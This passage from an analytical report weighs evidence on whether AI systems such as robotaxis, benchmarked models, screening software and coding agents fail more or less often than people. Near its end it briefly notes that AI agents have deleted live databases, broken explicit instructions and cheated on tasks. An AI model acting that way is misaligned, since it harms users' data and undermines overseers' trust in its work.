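Whether the robotaxi passes depends on the standard. It might have passed a test like NIEON, which would compare its braking with that of an attentive human at the same speed. The dragging wouldn't have counted, because Scanlon and colleagues measure injury risk only for the first collision. The robotaxi fails the standard of a careful and competent driver from the start, because such a driver would have slowed for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The dragging would also fail any standard based on a reasonable person.

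One crash, however horrible, is weak evidence about a fleet's average safety, as a supporter of positive risk balance can point out. But Cruise had not shown that its average was good. Its claim of 65% fewer collisions relied on the disputed ride-hail benchmark, and Chen and Shladover had found that its crash rate was higher than that of Uber drivers. We therefore can't conclude from the crash that the public rejected a fleet known to be safer than people.

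The Cruise crash is also a messy test of Koopman's prediction. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, but regulators had already penalised the company for withholding information about the dragging, and nobody can say how the public would have reacted if Cruise had been open about it. The crash better supports his point about negligence. Driving on with a person under the car is a specific defect that engineers should fix at once, and a lower crash rate elsewhere doesn't make it acceptable.

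### When many cars fail at once

On December 20, 2025, a large power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco. Many Waymos stopped and blocked major intersections (Zipper 2026, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that the remote staff who assist the cars may have contributed to the stoppages.

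A stationary car rarely injures anyone, so that evening would barely affect a comparison of injury crashes. A broader measure of harm could include blocked ambulances and stranded passengers, but the average would still hide the main problem, that the cars failed at the same time.

Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on a given day. If the cars fail independently, about one stalls each day, and ten or more would stall on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If they all stall for the same reason, none stall on most days, but about once every three years all 1,000 stop together. The average number of stalls is the same in both cases, but 1,000 cars stopping together could keep fire engines from reaching a fire, whereas one stalled car is a nuisance to the drivers behind it.

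People make mistakes together too, for example in fog or on ice, but they don't all run the same software or wait for the same support centre. Shared failures also make a long record less informative. The 3/n rule assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. If a fault appears only when a city loses power, the relevant exposure is the number of power cuts, and millions of miles driven on ordinary days add almost no evidence about it.

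Koopman's question about whether a person would have done better does identify this failure, because most people can take turns at an intersection with dark lights. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that "like 95%" of the situations where automated vehicles crash or disengage would be routine for a person. That is an offhand estimate, but if it is even roughly right, the cars' remaining failures will often look foolish to people. Judging the cars one at a time would still miss much of the harm, because stopping is a sensible response when one car cannot handle a situation but a bad one when hundreds cannot.

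### "Ten times safer, never worse"

Families for Safe Streets, an advocacy group founded by people whose relatives were killed or seriously injured in traffic, proposed a stricter rule in June 2026. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), the group says that using the human baseline is like judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt.

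The rule in Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* has two parts, called Gain and Guard. Before full commercial use, a fleet must show at least a tenfold reduction in the rates of deaths, injuries and crashes relative to human driving, averaged over all the settings where it may operate, weighted by how much it drives in each. It must also not increase those rates in any single setting, such as a particular area, type of road or kind of weather. The second part stops a company from hiding poor driving in one setting behind good results in another.

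The group responds to Kalra and Groves by proposing deployment in stages. A fleet that is two or four times safer than human drivers could run supervised pilot projects while it improves. This would give the public some of the benefit of early deployment, but most of that benefit would still have to wait for the tenfold reduction.

Changing Lanes, whose author contributed to the proposal, argues that a tenfold reduction in crashes is realistic because Waymo has already reached it. Tenfold means 90% fewer crashes, and Waymo's figures meet that mark only for crashes with serious injury or death, which are down 95%. Injury crashes overall are down 82%, or about 5.6-fold, and nobody can yet tell whether Waymo has reached tenfold for deaths alone.

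The remaining gap may be hard to close with better software. Human drivers would have had 1,024 injury crashes over Waymo's mileage, so the tenfold rule would allow Waymo 102. Waymo had 88 in rear-end crashes alone, and in most of those another vehicle probably ran into the Waymo. As long as people drive most of the other cars, even a car that never makes a mistake might not achieve a tenfold cut in all injury crashes. Counting only crashes to which the driverless car contributed would avoid this problem, but the human baseline would have to be restricted in the same way.

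The second part of the rule is hard to verify because there is too little data. Proving that a fleet's death rate is no higher than the national rate takes slightly more miles without a death than Waymo has driven in total, and the rule would require this proof separately for every setting.

A fleet that is safer than human drivers could also look worse than them in some settings by chance. Suppose there are 20 settings, and human drivers would have had two injury crashes in each over the same mileage. A fleet that is twice as safe everywhere would have an 81% chance of having three or more crashes in at least one setting. A fleet that is ten times safer would have only a 2% chance. But even having no crashes in a setting wouldn't prove that the fleet was no worse than human drivers there, because the 95% upper bound would be three crashes, which is above the human figure of two.

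Changing Lanes suggests judging each setting by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and illegal driving, with minimum sample sizes agreed in advance. This would make the second part much easier to apply, but it would no longer measure deaths directly. The rule would also compare settings rather than groups of people, so a fleet could injure more pedestrians and fewer passengers within one neighbourhood and still comply, a gap that Koopman's first argument exposes. The proposal partly covers this by requiring cars to detect people equally well whatever their skin tone, age, body type or mobility device.

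## Can a human baseline be made by testing people on the same tasks?

Testing people on the same tasks can produce a human baseline if the errors are common enough to appear in a few hundred attempts. Police and insurers record human crashes, but there are no comparable public records of how often accountants misread a spreadsheet or consultants give a client dangerous advice. Researchers can instead hire people to do the same tasks as the AI system, count the attempts, and apply one definition of failure to both. The quality of the baseline depends on whom they hire, how closely the test resembles the job, and how many attempts they can afford.

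### Common faults in tests of people

Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI research in a 2025 paper, *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines*. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, list the main problems the review found: samples that were small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and no measure of uncertainty.

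A small sample can hide a real difference or suggest one that doesn't exist. If ten people take a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval around their average extends about 11 points either way. A reader who sees only the averages can't tell whether a model that scores 5 points higher is better than people.

People and models often get different questions because testing people is expensive. Researchers may give people a shortened test, or only questions from their own field, while the model answers every question. People tested only in their own field will score higher than they would on the full test.

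As with drivers, the right sample depends on the claim being tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, tested under the same conditions as the AI system. That sample suits the paper's aim of comparing AI with human thinking in general, but it would not suit a comparison with people in a particular job.

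Even with the right people, small details of the test can decide whether a model beats them. *HumanVQA* asked 153 people questions about images. People answered 67% correctly when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first score, but only 6 beat the second.

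Some of the human errors in that study had little to do with ability. On a set of questions about small details in large images, people never averaged more than 61%, although the original researchers had reported a human score of 99%. People couldn't zoom in, so the details may have been too small to see on a screen of fixed size.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI developers should report about such tests. At a minimum, a developer should report how many people it tested, their qualifications and scores, and the time and tools they were allowed. For full credit, it should also explain how it recruited and motivated them, how long they actually spent, how uncertain the scores are, and how the human test differed from the AI's. A developer that tested no people should explain why and offer another comparison, such as a danger threshold set by a panel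 of experts.

STREAM covers tests of whether a model knows enough about chemical or biological weapons to be dangerous. If the people in such a test are poorly motivated, their scores will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. The same fault makes a system look safer when the claim is that it fails less often than people. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to find good human participants for a weapons test, but not for a test meant to show that their product beats people. STREAM also applies only to reporting, so a developer could fully comply while using a poor baseline, provided it described the baseline honestly.

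### Human failures on METR's software tasks

One of the largest sets of human attempts comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The researchers wanted to know how long each task takes a person, so that they could describe a model by the length of task it completes half the time. Their data can look like a human failure rate, but they weren't trying to measure how often people fail.

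People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at very short tasks, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. In the sets of longer tasks, which take from a minute to 30 hours, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%.

This doesn't mean that professionals fail at half of their work, because failure on most of the longer tasks meant missing a target score the researchers had set. Some people lacked the expertise for the task they got, and others gave up for unclear reasons. Kwa and colleagues paid bonuses for success and speed, which encouraged people to guess quickly or abandon a hard task for one where they expected to earn more. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* makes a similar complaint and adds that the attempts mostly ended at eight hours whether or not the person had finished.

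The denominator is also unclear. An appendix gives the same 286 successes out of about 460 attempts on HCAST, the larger of the two sets of longer tasks. The other hundred or so attempts were presumably on RE-Bench, a set of research problems where people had eight hours to get the best score they could, with no target score. Leaving those out lowers the human failure rate from 49% to 38%. The 5% failure rate on the very short tasks is probably too low, because the researchers dropped any task that more than one person failed.

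The participants were also new to the work. In a separate test, Kwa and colleagues gave some real problems from METR's own code to contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. On one problem, a maintainer got full marks in 20 minutes, while a contractor took 113 minutes and scored 0.25 out of 1, meaning the code needed changes before anyone could use it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its participants to new hires or freelancers. They are a reasonable baseline for a company choosing between a freelancer and an AI agent, but a poor baseline for one deciding whether to replace an experienced employee.

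*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online post, argues for comparing models with these human success rates anyway, since people also fail more often as tasks get longer. It measures the task length at which a model stops doing at least as well as people. The result depends heavily on how hard the people were trying. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, the length was apparently 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, the figure in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, it falls to 36 minutes. The post's author replies that the estimated date at which models match people moves much less, from early to late 2026. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but it doesn't show whether a particular model fails less often than people.

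Human data are scarcest for the long tasks that only the newest models can do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only 5 of these have measured human times, and the other 26 have estimates.

### Twelve accountants against Claude

Mercor, a company that builds AI benchmarks and sells data, hired 12 licensed accountants for a test of office work (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). They had about five and a half years' experience on average. Each had to close a company's books at the end of the month in four scenarios, which meant searching its files for the right figures, doing the calculations and filling in a table. The accountants scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each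 time.

On these four tasks, Claude was clearly better than the twelve people Mercor hired. Twelve is a small sample, but its size isn't the main weakness here. If the accountants' average scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the confidence interval around 37% would run from about 24% to 50%, still far below 100%. Even the best single attempt by an accountant scored about 90%.

However, four tasks are weak evidence about the rest of accounting. Twenty perfect attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% on these tasks. If the four tasks were a random sample of month-end work, perfect results on all of them would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% across such work.

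The tasks weren't a random sample either. Mercor simplified them from a benchmark designed to make AI models fail. They contained realistic traps that built on one another, so a single overlooked number could ruin the score. The task writers expected a junior accountant to get about 30% and a mid-level one about 55%. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and didn't know the company, whereas in an office somebody might catch the overlooked number before it mattered. An average of 37% therefore doesn't mean accountants get most of their figures wrong at work.

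The models' perfect scores also depended on the simplification. When the full benchmark came out, the best model met 56.4% of the grading criteria, according to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*. Even with eight tries per task, no model completely solved more than 21.5% of the tasks. The leading score in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* has since risen to 71.5%.

Barton acknowledges most of these limits and says the results don't mean accountants can be replaced. He also concludes that benchmarks should move towards work that was previously impossible for people or too expensive. Mercor's business is building such benchmarks, so it would be worth having someone else repeat the study with ordinary accounting tasks.

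### Catastrophic errors in GDPval

A score of 37% doesn't show how much harm the errors would do. OpenAI tried to measure severity in a much broader test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and real estate. For a public set of 220 tasks, professionals compared an AI model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which, though they could sometimes tell from the style. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons.

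The researchers then took work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version and asked other professionals how bad it was. The new graders rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. They rated about another 26% bad but not dangerous. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of cases they thought GPT-5's work was better than the human version.

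The 3% is a share of GPT-5's losses, not of all its work. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%, and the losses rated catastrophic were at most about 2% of all its work. Work that won or tied could also have contained dangerous errors, but nobody rated it for severity.

Patwardhan and colleagues report no such rating for the human work. Experts lost many of the comparisons too, and some of their losing work may have been dangerous, so the 3% can't show whether GPT-5 makes catastrophic errors more or less often than people. It would have been a modest addition to the study to have the same graders rate both sides without knowing which was which. Even then, the human figure might have made people look better than they usually are, because the experts had an average of 14 years' experience and reviewers had checked each task about five times.

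The bigger obstacle is the number of attempts needed. Suppose people make a catastrophic error in 2% of their work and an AI system does so in 1%. A study would need about 1,800 pieces of work from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The GDPval tasks took people an average of 404 minutes, worth $361 at median wages, so the human work would cost about $650,000. If the rates were 2 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000, the study would need about 185,000 pieces of work from each, and the human work would cost about $67 million.

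Tests also tend to leave out situations where rare harm occurs. Very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, partly to keep down the cost of testing people, according to Kwa and colleagues. A programmer who deletes the wrong file in a test can usually start again, but the same mistake at work might destroy a customer's data. Repeating such a test thousands of times would measure the rate of ordinary errors precisely but reveal little about destructive ones.

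### Random assignment in Swedish breast screening

Researchers can avoid artificial tasks by randomly assigning real cases to people working with or without AI, then tracking the outcomes. The Swedish MASAI trial did this with breast screening. Its final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

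The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them spot suspicious areas.

The main measure of failure was interval cancer, a breast cancer that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. This definition is the same for both groups and doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. Random assignment made the two groups of women similar, and the comparison group got the screening that Swedish women would otherwise have had. The trial therefore meets the conditions for a valid comparison better than any of the tests above.

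There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to count AI support as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in the rate. The upper limit of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, so AI support met that criterion. The trial didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

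Counting the cancers that radiologists found would have given a more impressive result. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. The final percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. But with those 76 extra detections, the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have stayed unnoticed until a later screening, and some might never have caused any trouble. Finding more cancers is useful, but only the later diagnoses could show whether screening with AI missed fewer dangerous ones.

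MASAI compares radiologists who have AI with radiologists who don't, which is the comparison a hospital needs when deciding whether to buy the software. But the trial can't show whether the software alone would miss fewer cancers than a radiologist, because at least one radiologist read each mammogram.

Even this trial was too small to show whether AI support prevents interval cancers. If the true rates were 1.55 and 1.76, a trial would need about 460,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the AI group's rate was lower. That is nearly nine times as many as MASAI had, even though interval cancers occur more than once in every thousand screenings.

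### People who no longer work without AI

A trial like MASAI needs people who are willing to work without AI, and such programmers are getting harder to find. METR (2026) described the problem in February, after trying to repeat an experiment on how AI tools affect programmers' speed. The new version included 57 experienced open-source developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

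Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder, but it thinks the developers' expectations of AI were the main cause.

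The experiment's results are therefore hard to interpret. In early 2025, METR had found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. In the new data, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who returned from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes the real gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing.

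METR was measuring speed, but a study of errors would have the same problem. If developers hold back the tasks they would struggle with alone, the remaining tasks are easier, and the human failure rate will look too low. Loss of practice could make the measured rate higher than it was when people always worked alone, because someone who has used AI for two years may now make more mistakes without it.

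Keeping people from using AI is also difficult. Kwa and colleagues threw out some human attempts because people had used AI tools against the rules, and they allowed those tools on the RE-Bench problems, which may have raised the human scores. Their paper is from 2025, and the tools have become much better and more common since.

METR is considering higher pay, shorter experiments and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. Fixed tasks would stop people from holding back difficult work, but developers might again have to work on code they don't know. METR could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study, though even more people might then refuse to join. In jobs where AI is still rare, researchers can record human work before AI becomes common. Where nearly everyone already uses AI, people working with it may be the more useful comparison group, because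 a new system would replace them.

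## Do coding agents introduce more faults than human programmers?

Nobody has shown whether coding agents introduce more or fewer faults than human programmers. Some studies of public code find fewer faults in agents' work and others find more, but differences in the tasks or in how faults were counted could explain most of these results. Public code is still useful evidence because it includes a huge amount of ordinary work, and researchers can study it without recruiting programmers for an experiment.

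Programmers keep a project's code and its history in a repository. A commit is a saved set of changes. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to the project, which other people can review before they merge it. The history usually shows who made a change and what happened to the code afterwards, so researchers can count changes and look for signs that they introduced faults. Any such sign will be absent for some faults and present for some harmless changes.

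### Reverted changes

The simplest sign of a fault is a revert, a commit that undoes an earlier change. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents and compared agents' commits with human commits in the same projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged pull requests from five agents and people for 90 days.

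| Agent | Study | Agent's changes reverted | Human changes reverted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Khosravani and Mockus | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.68 |
| OpenHands | Khosravani and Mockus | 1.38% | 1.03% | 1.34 |
| Aider | Khosravani and Mockus | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.18 |
| OpenAI Codex | Kraishan | 6.1% | 11.5% | 0.53 |
| Claude Code | Kraishan | 10.5% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Cursor | Kraishan | 11.4% | 11.5% | 0.99 |
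| GitHub Copilot | Kraishan | 12.5% | 11.5% | 1.09 |
| Devin | Kraishan | 14.5% | 11.5% | 1.26 |

In the first study, Claude Code's commits had 32% fewer reverts than human commits (about 5 fewer per 1,000 commits), and OpenHands' had 34% more (about 3.5 more per 1,000). Khosravani and Mockus suggest that people use OpenHands more in new projects, where they try things out and discard them. That may explain part of the difference, but the human commits came from the same projects.

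In the second study, only Codex and Devin differed clearly from people. The human rate is about ten times as high as in the first study. A pull request can contain many commits, which explains some of the gap, but the method probably explains more. Kraishan looked at the most-changed file in each pull request and counted later commits to it whose messages mentioned a revert. The paper describes no check that the revert undid that pull request rather than someone else's change to the same file. Without such a check, a frequently edited file would have a high revert rate whoever edited it.

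The five agents together had a revert rate of about 7.7%, compared with 11.5% for humans, but the agents' rate is 13% without Codex, which supplied three-quarters of their merged pull requests. The human pull requests came from 810 repositories, while most of the agents' came from other repositories, so Codex's low rate could partly reflect the projects that used it.

A count of reverts also leaves out any fault that a programmer fixes with a new change, and it sometimes includes sound code that people reverted because they changed their minds.

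### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

Researchers can also start from a repair and work backwards. The usual method is SZZ, which dates from 2005 and takes its name from its inventors' initials. A bug in Pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, shows how it works. As Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, the project merged a change to how Pytest recognises a virtual environment, a self-contained folder of installed packages. The new code looked for a standard marker file. Conda, a popular package manager, didn't create that file, so Pytest began collecting test files from installed packages. The problem surfaced 23 days later, and the project merged a repair on day 25. SZZ would proceed like this:

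1. Find a commit that fixes a bug, here the repair on day 25.
2. List the lines that the repair deleted or rewrote.
3. Look up which earlier commit last changed each of those lines.
4. Label that commit as bug-inducing.

Suppose the repair rewrote three lines, two from the faulty change and one from an older commit. SZZ would trace the fault to both commits, even though the older one didn't cause it. Patel and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing the pull request that contributed the most lines. If the repair had only added a check for conda, SZZ would have had no old line to trace and would have identified no commit.

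Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, used a version of SZZ that had been tested earlier. In that test, 39% of the commits it flagged had caused a bug (precision), and it flagged 67% of the commits that had caused one (recall).

Errors this common make real differences look smaller. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 human changes introduce a bug. SZZ would correctly flag 67 of them, along with about 105 harmless changes, for a total of 172. If agents introduced half as many bugs and SZZ flagged the same number of their harmless changes, the total would be 138 per 1,000 agent changes, so a 50% reduction in bugs would look like a 20% reduction.

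SZZ also counts a bug only if someone notices and fixes it. *PROBE* (2026) estimates that, at maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs that agents find would remain unfixed for at least a decade. Maintainers mostly fix visible failures, while agents more often find subtle errors in logic. So a programmer or agent whose mistakes are subtle would look better under SZZ than one whose mistakes crash the program.

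Mazloomzadeh and colleagues applied the method to 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and 2,275 from people, all in Python projects. They divided the time each project had used agents into four equal periods. SZZ identified a smaller share of the agents' pull requests as introducing faults in every period, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last period (p = 0.021), and the researchers describe it as negligible in size.

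Testing each period separately understates this evidence. Combining the four results gives a p-value of about 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although pull requests from the same project aren't fully independent. "Negligible" is also a conventional label for a small correlation. If SZZ traced faults to a fifth of all pull requests in the last period, the reported effect would correspond to about 17% of agents' pull requests and 23% of people's, a difference that might well matter to a software company.

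Khosravani and Mockus used a rougher version of SZZ. For each bug fix by a person, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code had made that commit 0.33 times as often as its share of all commits would predict, OpenHands 0.38 times and Aider 0.56 times. They call this their weakest evidence, because 15% to 46% of later commits were missing from their data and the previous commit in the data was often not the actual previous one. Counting only fixes by people also leaves out faults that agents repaired themselves, which favours the agents.

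### Follow-up fixes

A third study, *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), looked for repairs without tracing individual lines and got the opposite result. It searched for fixes that edited the same file within 30 days of a merge, then used an AI model to judge whether each fix repaired a fault from the original change. The model agreed with a human annotator about as often as two annotators agreed with each other.

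Of 2,012 agent pull requests, 74 needed such a fix (3.68%), compared with 95 of 4,063 human ones (2.34%). Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

This result is probably biased against the agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues took both the original changes and the fixes from AIDev, a public dataset that includes only a sample of human pull requests. They used 5,044 merged human pull requests. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked at just 489 Python repositories over a somewhat longer period and counted about 211,000 closed pull requests that didn't come from the five agents. Most human-written fixes are therefore probably missing from the sample.

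The missing fixes matter more for human code because, in the sample, people wrote 89% of the fixes to human changes but only 27% of the fixes to agents' changes. By a rough calculation, if the sample contains less than about 45% of the human-written fixes, adding the rest would remove or reverse the difference between the two groups. The researchers used the same search for both groups, but that doesn't correct for this imbalance.

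Thirty days is also short, because the median time between a faulty change and its repair was 88 days in the 212 cases that Patel and colleagues collected.

### Warnings from code scanners

A code scanner searches for risky patterns without running the program, so it can find faults that nobody has noticed, but its warnings may not be faults. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, found that 47% of the ordinary defect warnings for human Python code came from one rule, which experienced programmers often break on purpose. Kraishan found that one of his search patterns had inflated the number of security warnings of one type about 150-fold before he corrected it.

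Cotroneo and colleagues took about 507,000 functions (small units of code) that people had written for public projects, and compared them with versions that three AI models wrote from the same descriptions. In Python, a security scanner flagged 5.6% of the human functions and 5.7% to 8.0% of the AI ones, depending on the model. In Java, it flagged 3.0% of the human functions and 6.1% to 19.6% of the AI ones. Some of the extra warnings were for serious weaknesses such as command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on the computer. The AI models' Python code had three to six times as many command injection warnings as the human code.

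The size of the gap depends on whether security warnings are counted per function or per line. Python functions written by Qwen2.5-Coder, one of the models, had 33% more warnings on average than functions written by people. They were also about a third as long, so they had 3.8 times as many warnings per line.

These results are weak evidence about today's coding agents. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo from April 2023, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, all long superseded. They wrote each function without seeing the project, running the code or getting a review. The human functions came from finished projects, where other people had probably already caught some mistakes.

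Kraishan scanned real pull requests and found security warnings in 2.9% of those by agents and 4.6% of those by people. Claude Code was the exception, with warnings in 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so the scanner had far more code to check.

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) gives the best-known figure against AI code. The company, which sells an AI tool for reviewing code, compared 320 pull requests that showed signs of AI help with 150 that didn't. The first group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request, about 1.7 times the second group's 6.45. For critical and major issues, the ratio was between 1.4 and 1.7.

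The issue count includes untidy formatting and inconsistent names, so "1.7 times more issues" does not mean 1.7 times more bugs. The company also counted issues per pull request rather than per line. If the AI pull requests were 1.7 times as long as the human ones, both would have the same number of issues per line.

CodeRabbit's two accounts of the study conflict. The company's own post reports that missing error checks are nearly twice as common in AI code, but *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, a Stack Overflow article that CodeRabbit sponsored, reports that AI code is almost twice as likely to include such checks. CodeRabbit sells code review, so it has an interest in finding problems, and this conflict is another reason not to rely on its number.

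### Deployments that cause an incident

Companies often care most about whether a change breaks the service their customers use. The change failure rate measures this as the share of deployments (releases of new code to users) that cause an incident, such as an outage. It excludes harmless warnings, but it also misses faults that don't trigger an incident, such as a wrong total on an invoice. A deployment can combine changes from people and agents, which makes it hard to tell whose change caused an incident.

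None of these studies compares this rate for agents and people. CodeRabbit cites a finding that pull requests per author rose by 20% in a year while incidents per pull request rose by 23.5%. ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* attributes the finding to a report by the software company Cortex. Together, the two increases mean about 48% more incidents per author.

The figures don't separate agents' changes from human ones. If human changes stayed as reliable as before, agents' changes would have to cause incidents at almost twice the human rate to explain the increase, assuming agents wrote a quarter of all changes, or at about 1.5 times the human rate if they wrote half. But human changes may also have become less reliable, for instance because reviewers had more code to check and less time for each change.

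### Why the studies disagree

Agents and people get different tasks, and an agent that gets more of the low-risk work will have fewer reverts even if it is no better than people at any single task. Khosravani and Mockus found that 55% of Claude Code's commits were bug fixes, compared with 42% of human commits in the same projects. The mix of tasks can also differ depending on whether a study looks at pull requests or direct commits. New features made up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but only 21% of its classified direct commits.

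Most of these studies also count only merged changes, so they measure agents and their human reviewers together. In Kraishan's data, projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, 76% of the human ones, 54% of Devin's and 43% of Copilot's. Reviewers had already rejected much of Devin's and Copilot's work, though not always because of a fault. The amount of checking also varies widely. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

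Many of the changes that agents make carry no label. A search for Claude Code's own account finds only 3.3% of the commits that Khosravani and Mockus identified by combining several methods. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note that 5% of AIDev's supposedly human pull requests contain explicit signs of an agent, and others may contain agents' work without any sign. They tried to recognise unlabelled commits by content, but at best a third of the commits their software flagged had an agent's signature.

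Mislabeled changes usually make agents and humans look more alike. If agents had twice the human fault rate and had written a fifth of the changes labeled as human, the measured ratio would be 1.67 instead of 2.

Differences in the size of changes can bias the comparison in either direction. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, Claude Code's median commit changed 60 lines, compared with 21 for people. Its lower revert rate per commit is therefore more impressive, given that its commits are larger. But counting warnings per pull request can make an agent look worse just because it writes more code.

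Even studies of the same data can rank agents differently. Kraishan used AIDev, as did Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, and the two studies covered roughly the same months. Codex had the lowest revert rate of the five agents in Kraishan's study and the highest rate of follow-up fixes in the other. Perhaps developers repair Codex's mistakes instead of undoing its changes, or perhaps one of the measures is poor. Either way, ranking agents on one measure is not enough to rank their reliability.

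Finally, all of these comparisons with people concern superseded models. The data from Kraishan and from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues end in July 2025, and those from Mazloomzadeh and colleagues end in November 2025. Khosravani and Mockus's census of agents runs to April 2026, but their comparison of code quality uses data only up to autumn 2025. Products such as Claude Code and Codex have since moved to newer models under the same names.

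Patel and colleagues tested newer models on 212 tasks where the original programmer had introduced a bug that someone later had to fix. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed the task and avoided that bug in 24.5% of cases, so recent agents still miss many problems that the instructions don't mention. This result can't show that agents are worse than people, because the researchers chose only tasks where a person had failed, which fixes the human score at zero.

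### Supported claims and a fairer test

The data support some narrow claims about agents in 2025. Developers reverted commits labelled as Claude Code's somewhat less often than human commits in the same public projects. In popular Python projects, SZZ, an algorithm that traces bug fixes back to the changes that probably introduced the bugs, flagged a slightly smaller share of the agents' merged pull requests than of the human ones. Neither result shows how agents would do without human review or on the tasks that people kept for themselves. For security, the clearest evidence against AI comes from older models writing isolated functions, and it doesn't apply to agents whose work is tested and reviewed.

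A fair comparison would randomly assign real tasks to agents or people, much as METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task. Both groups would work on the same projects, and their changes would go through the same review. The company would record the author and any model version when each change was made, and people who didn't know the author would later judge which changes had caused bugs or incidents. The study would need to follow the changes for many months, since bugs can take that long to surface. If people on the project normally use AI tools, the human group should probably have them too.

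Such a test would have to be large. If the true revert rates were 1.6% for people and 1.1% for an agent, it would need about 8,300 changes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR's experiment had a little over 800 tasks in total. A large software company could collect enough changes, but the result would cover only faults in the code, not harm an agent does while working, such as deleting a database.

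## How often do people take the harmful actions that agents have taken?

Nobody knows whether AI agents delete live databases, break explicit instructions or cheat on their tasks more often than people do. Both have done all three. In January 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab meant to clear a spare database server but deleted data from the live one, and the company lost about six hours of data. Examples are easy to find for both agents and people, but they don't show how often either fails.

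### Three incidents

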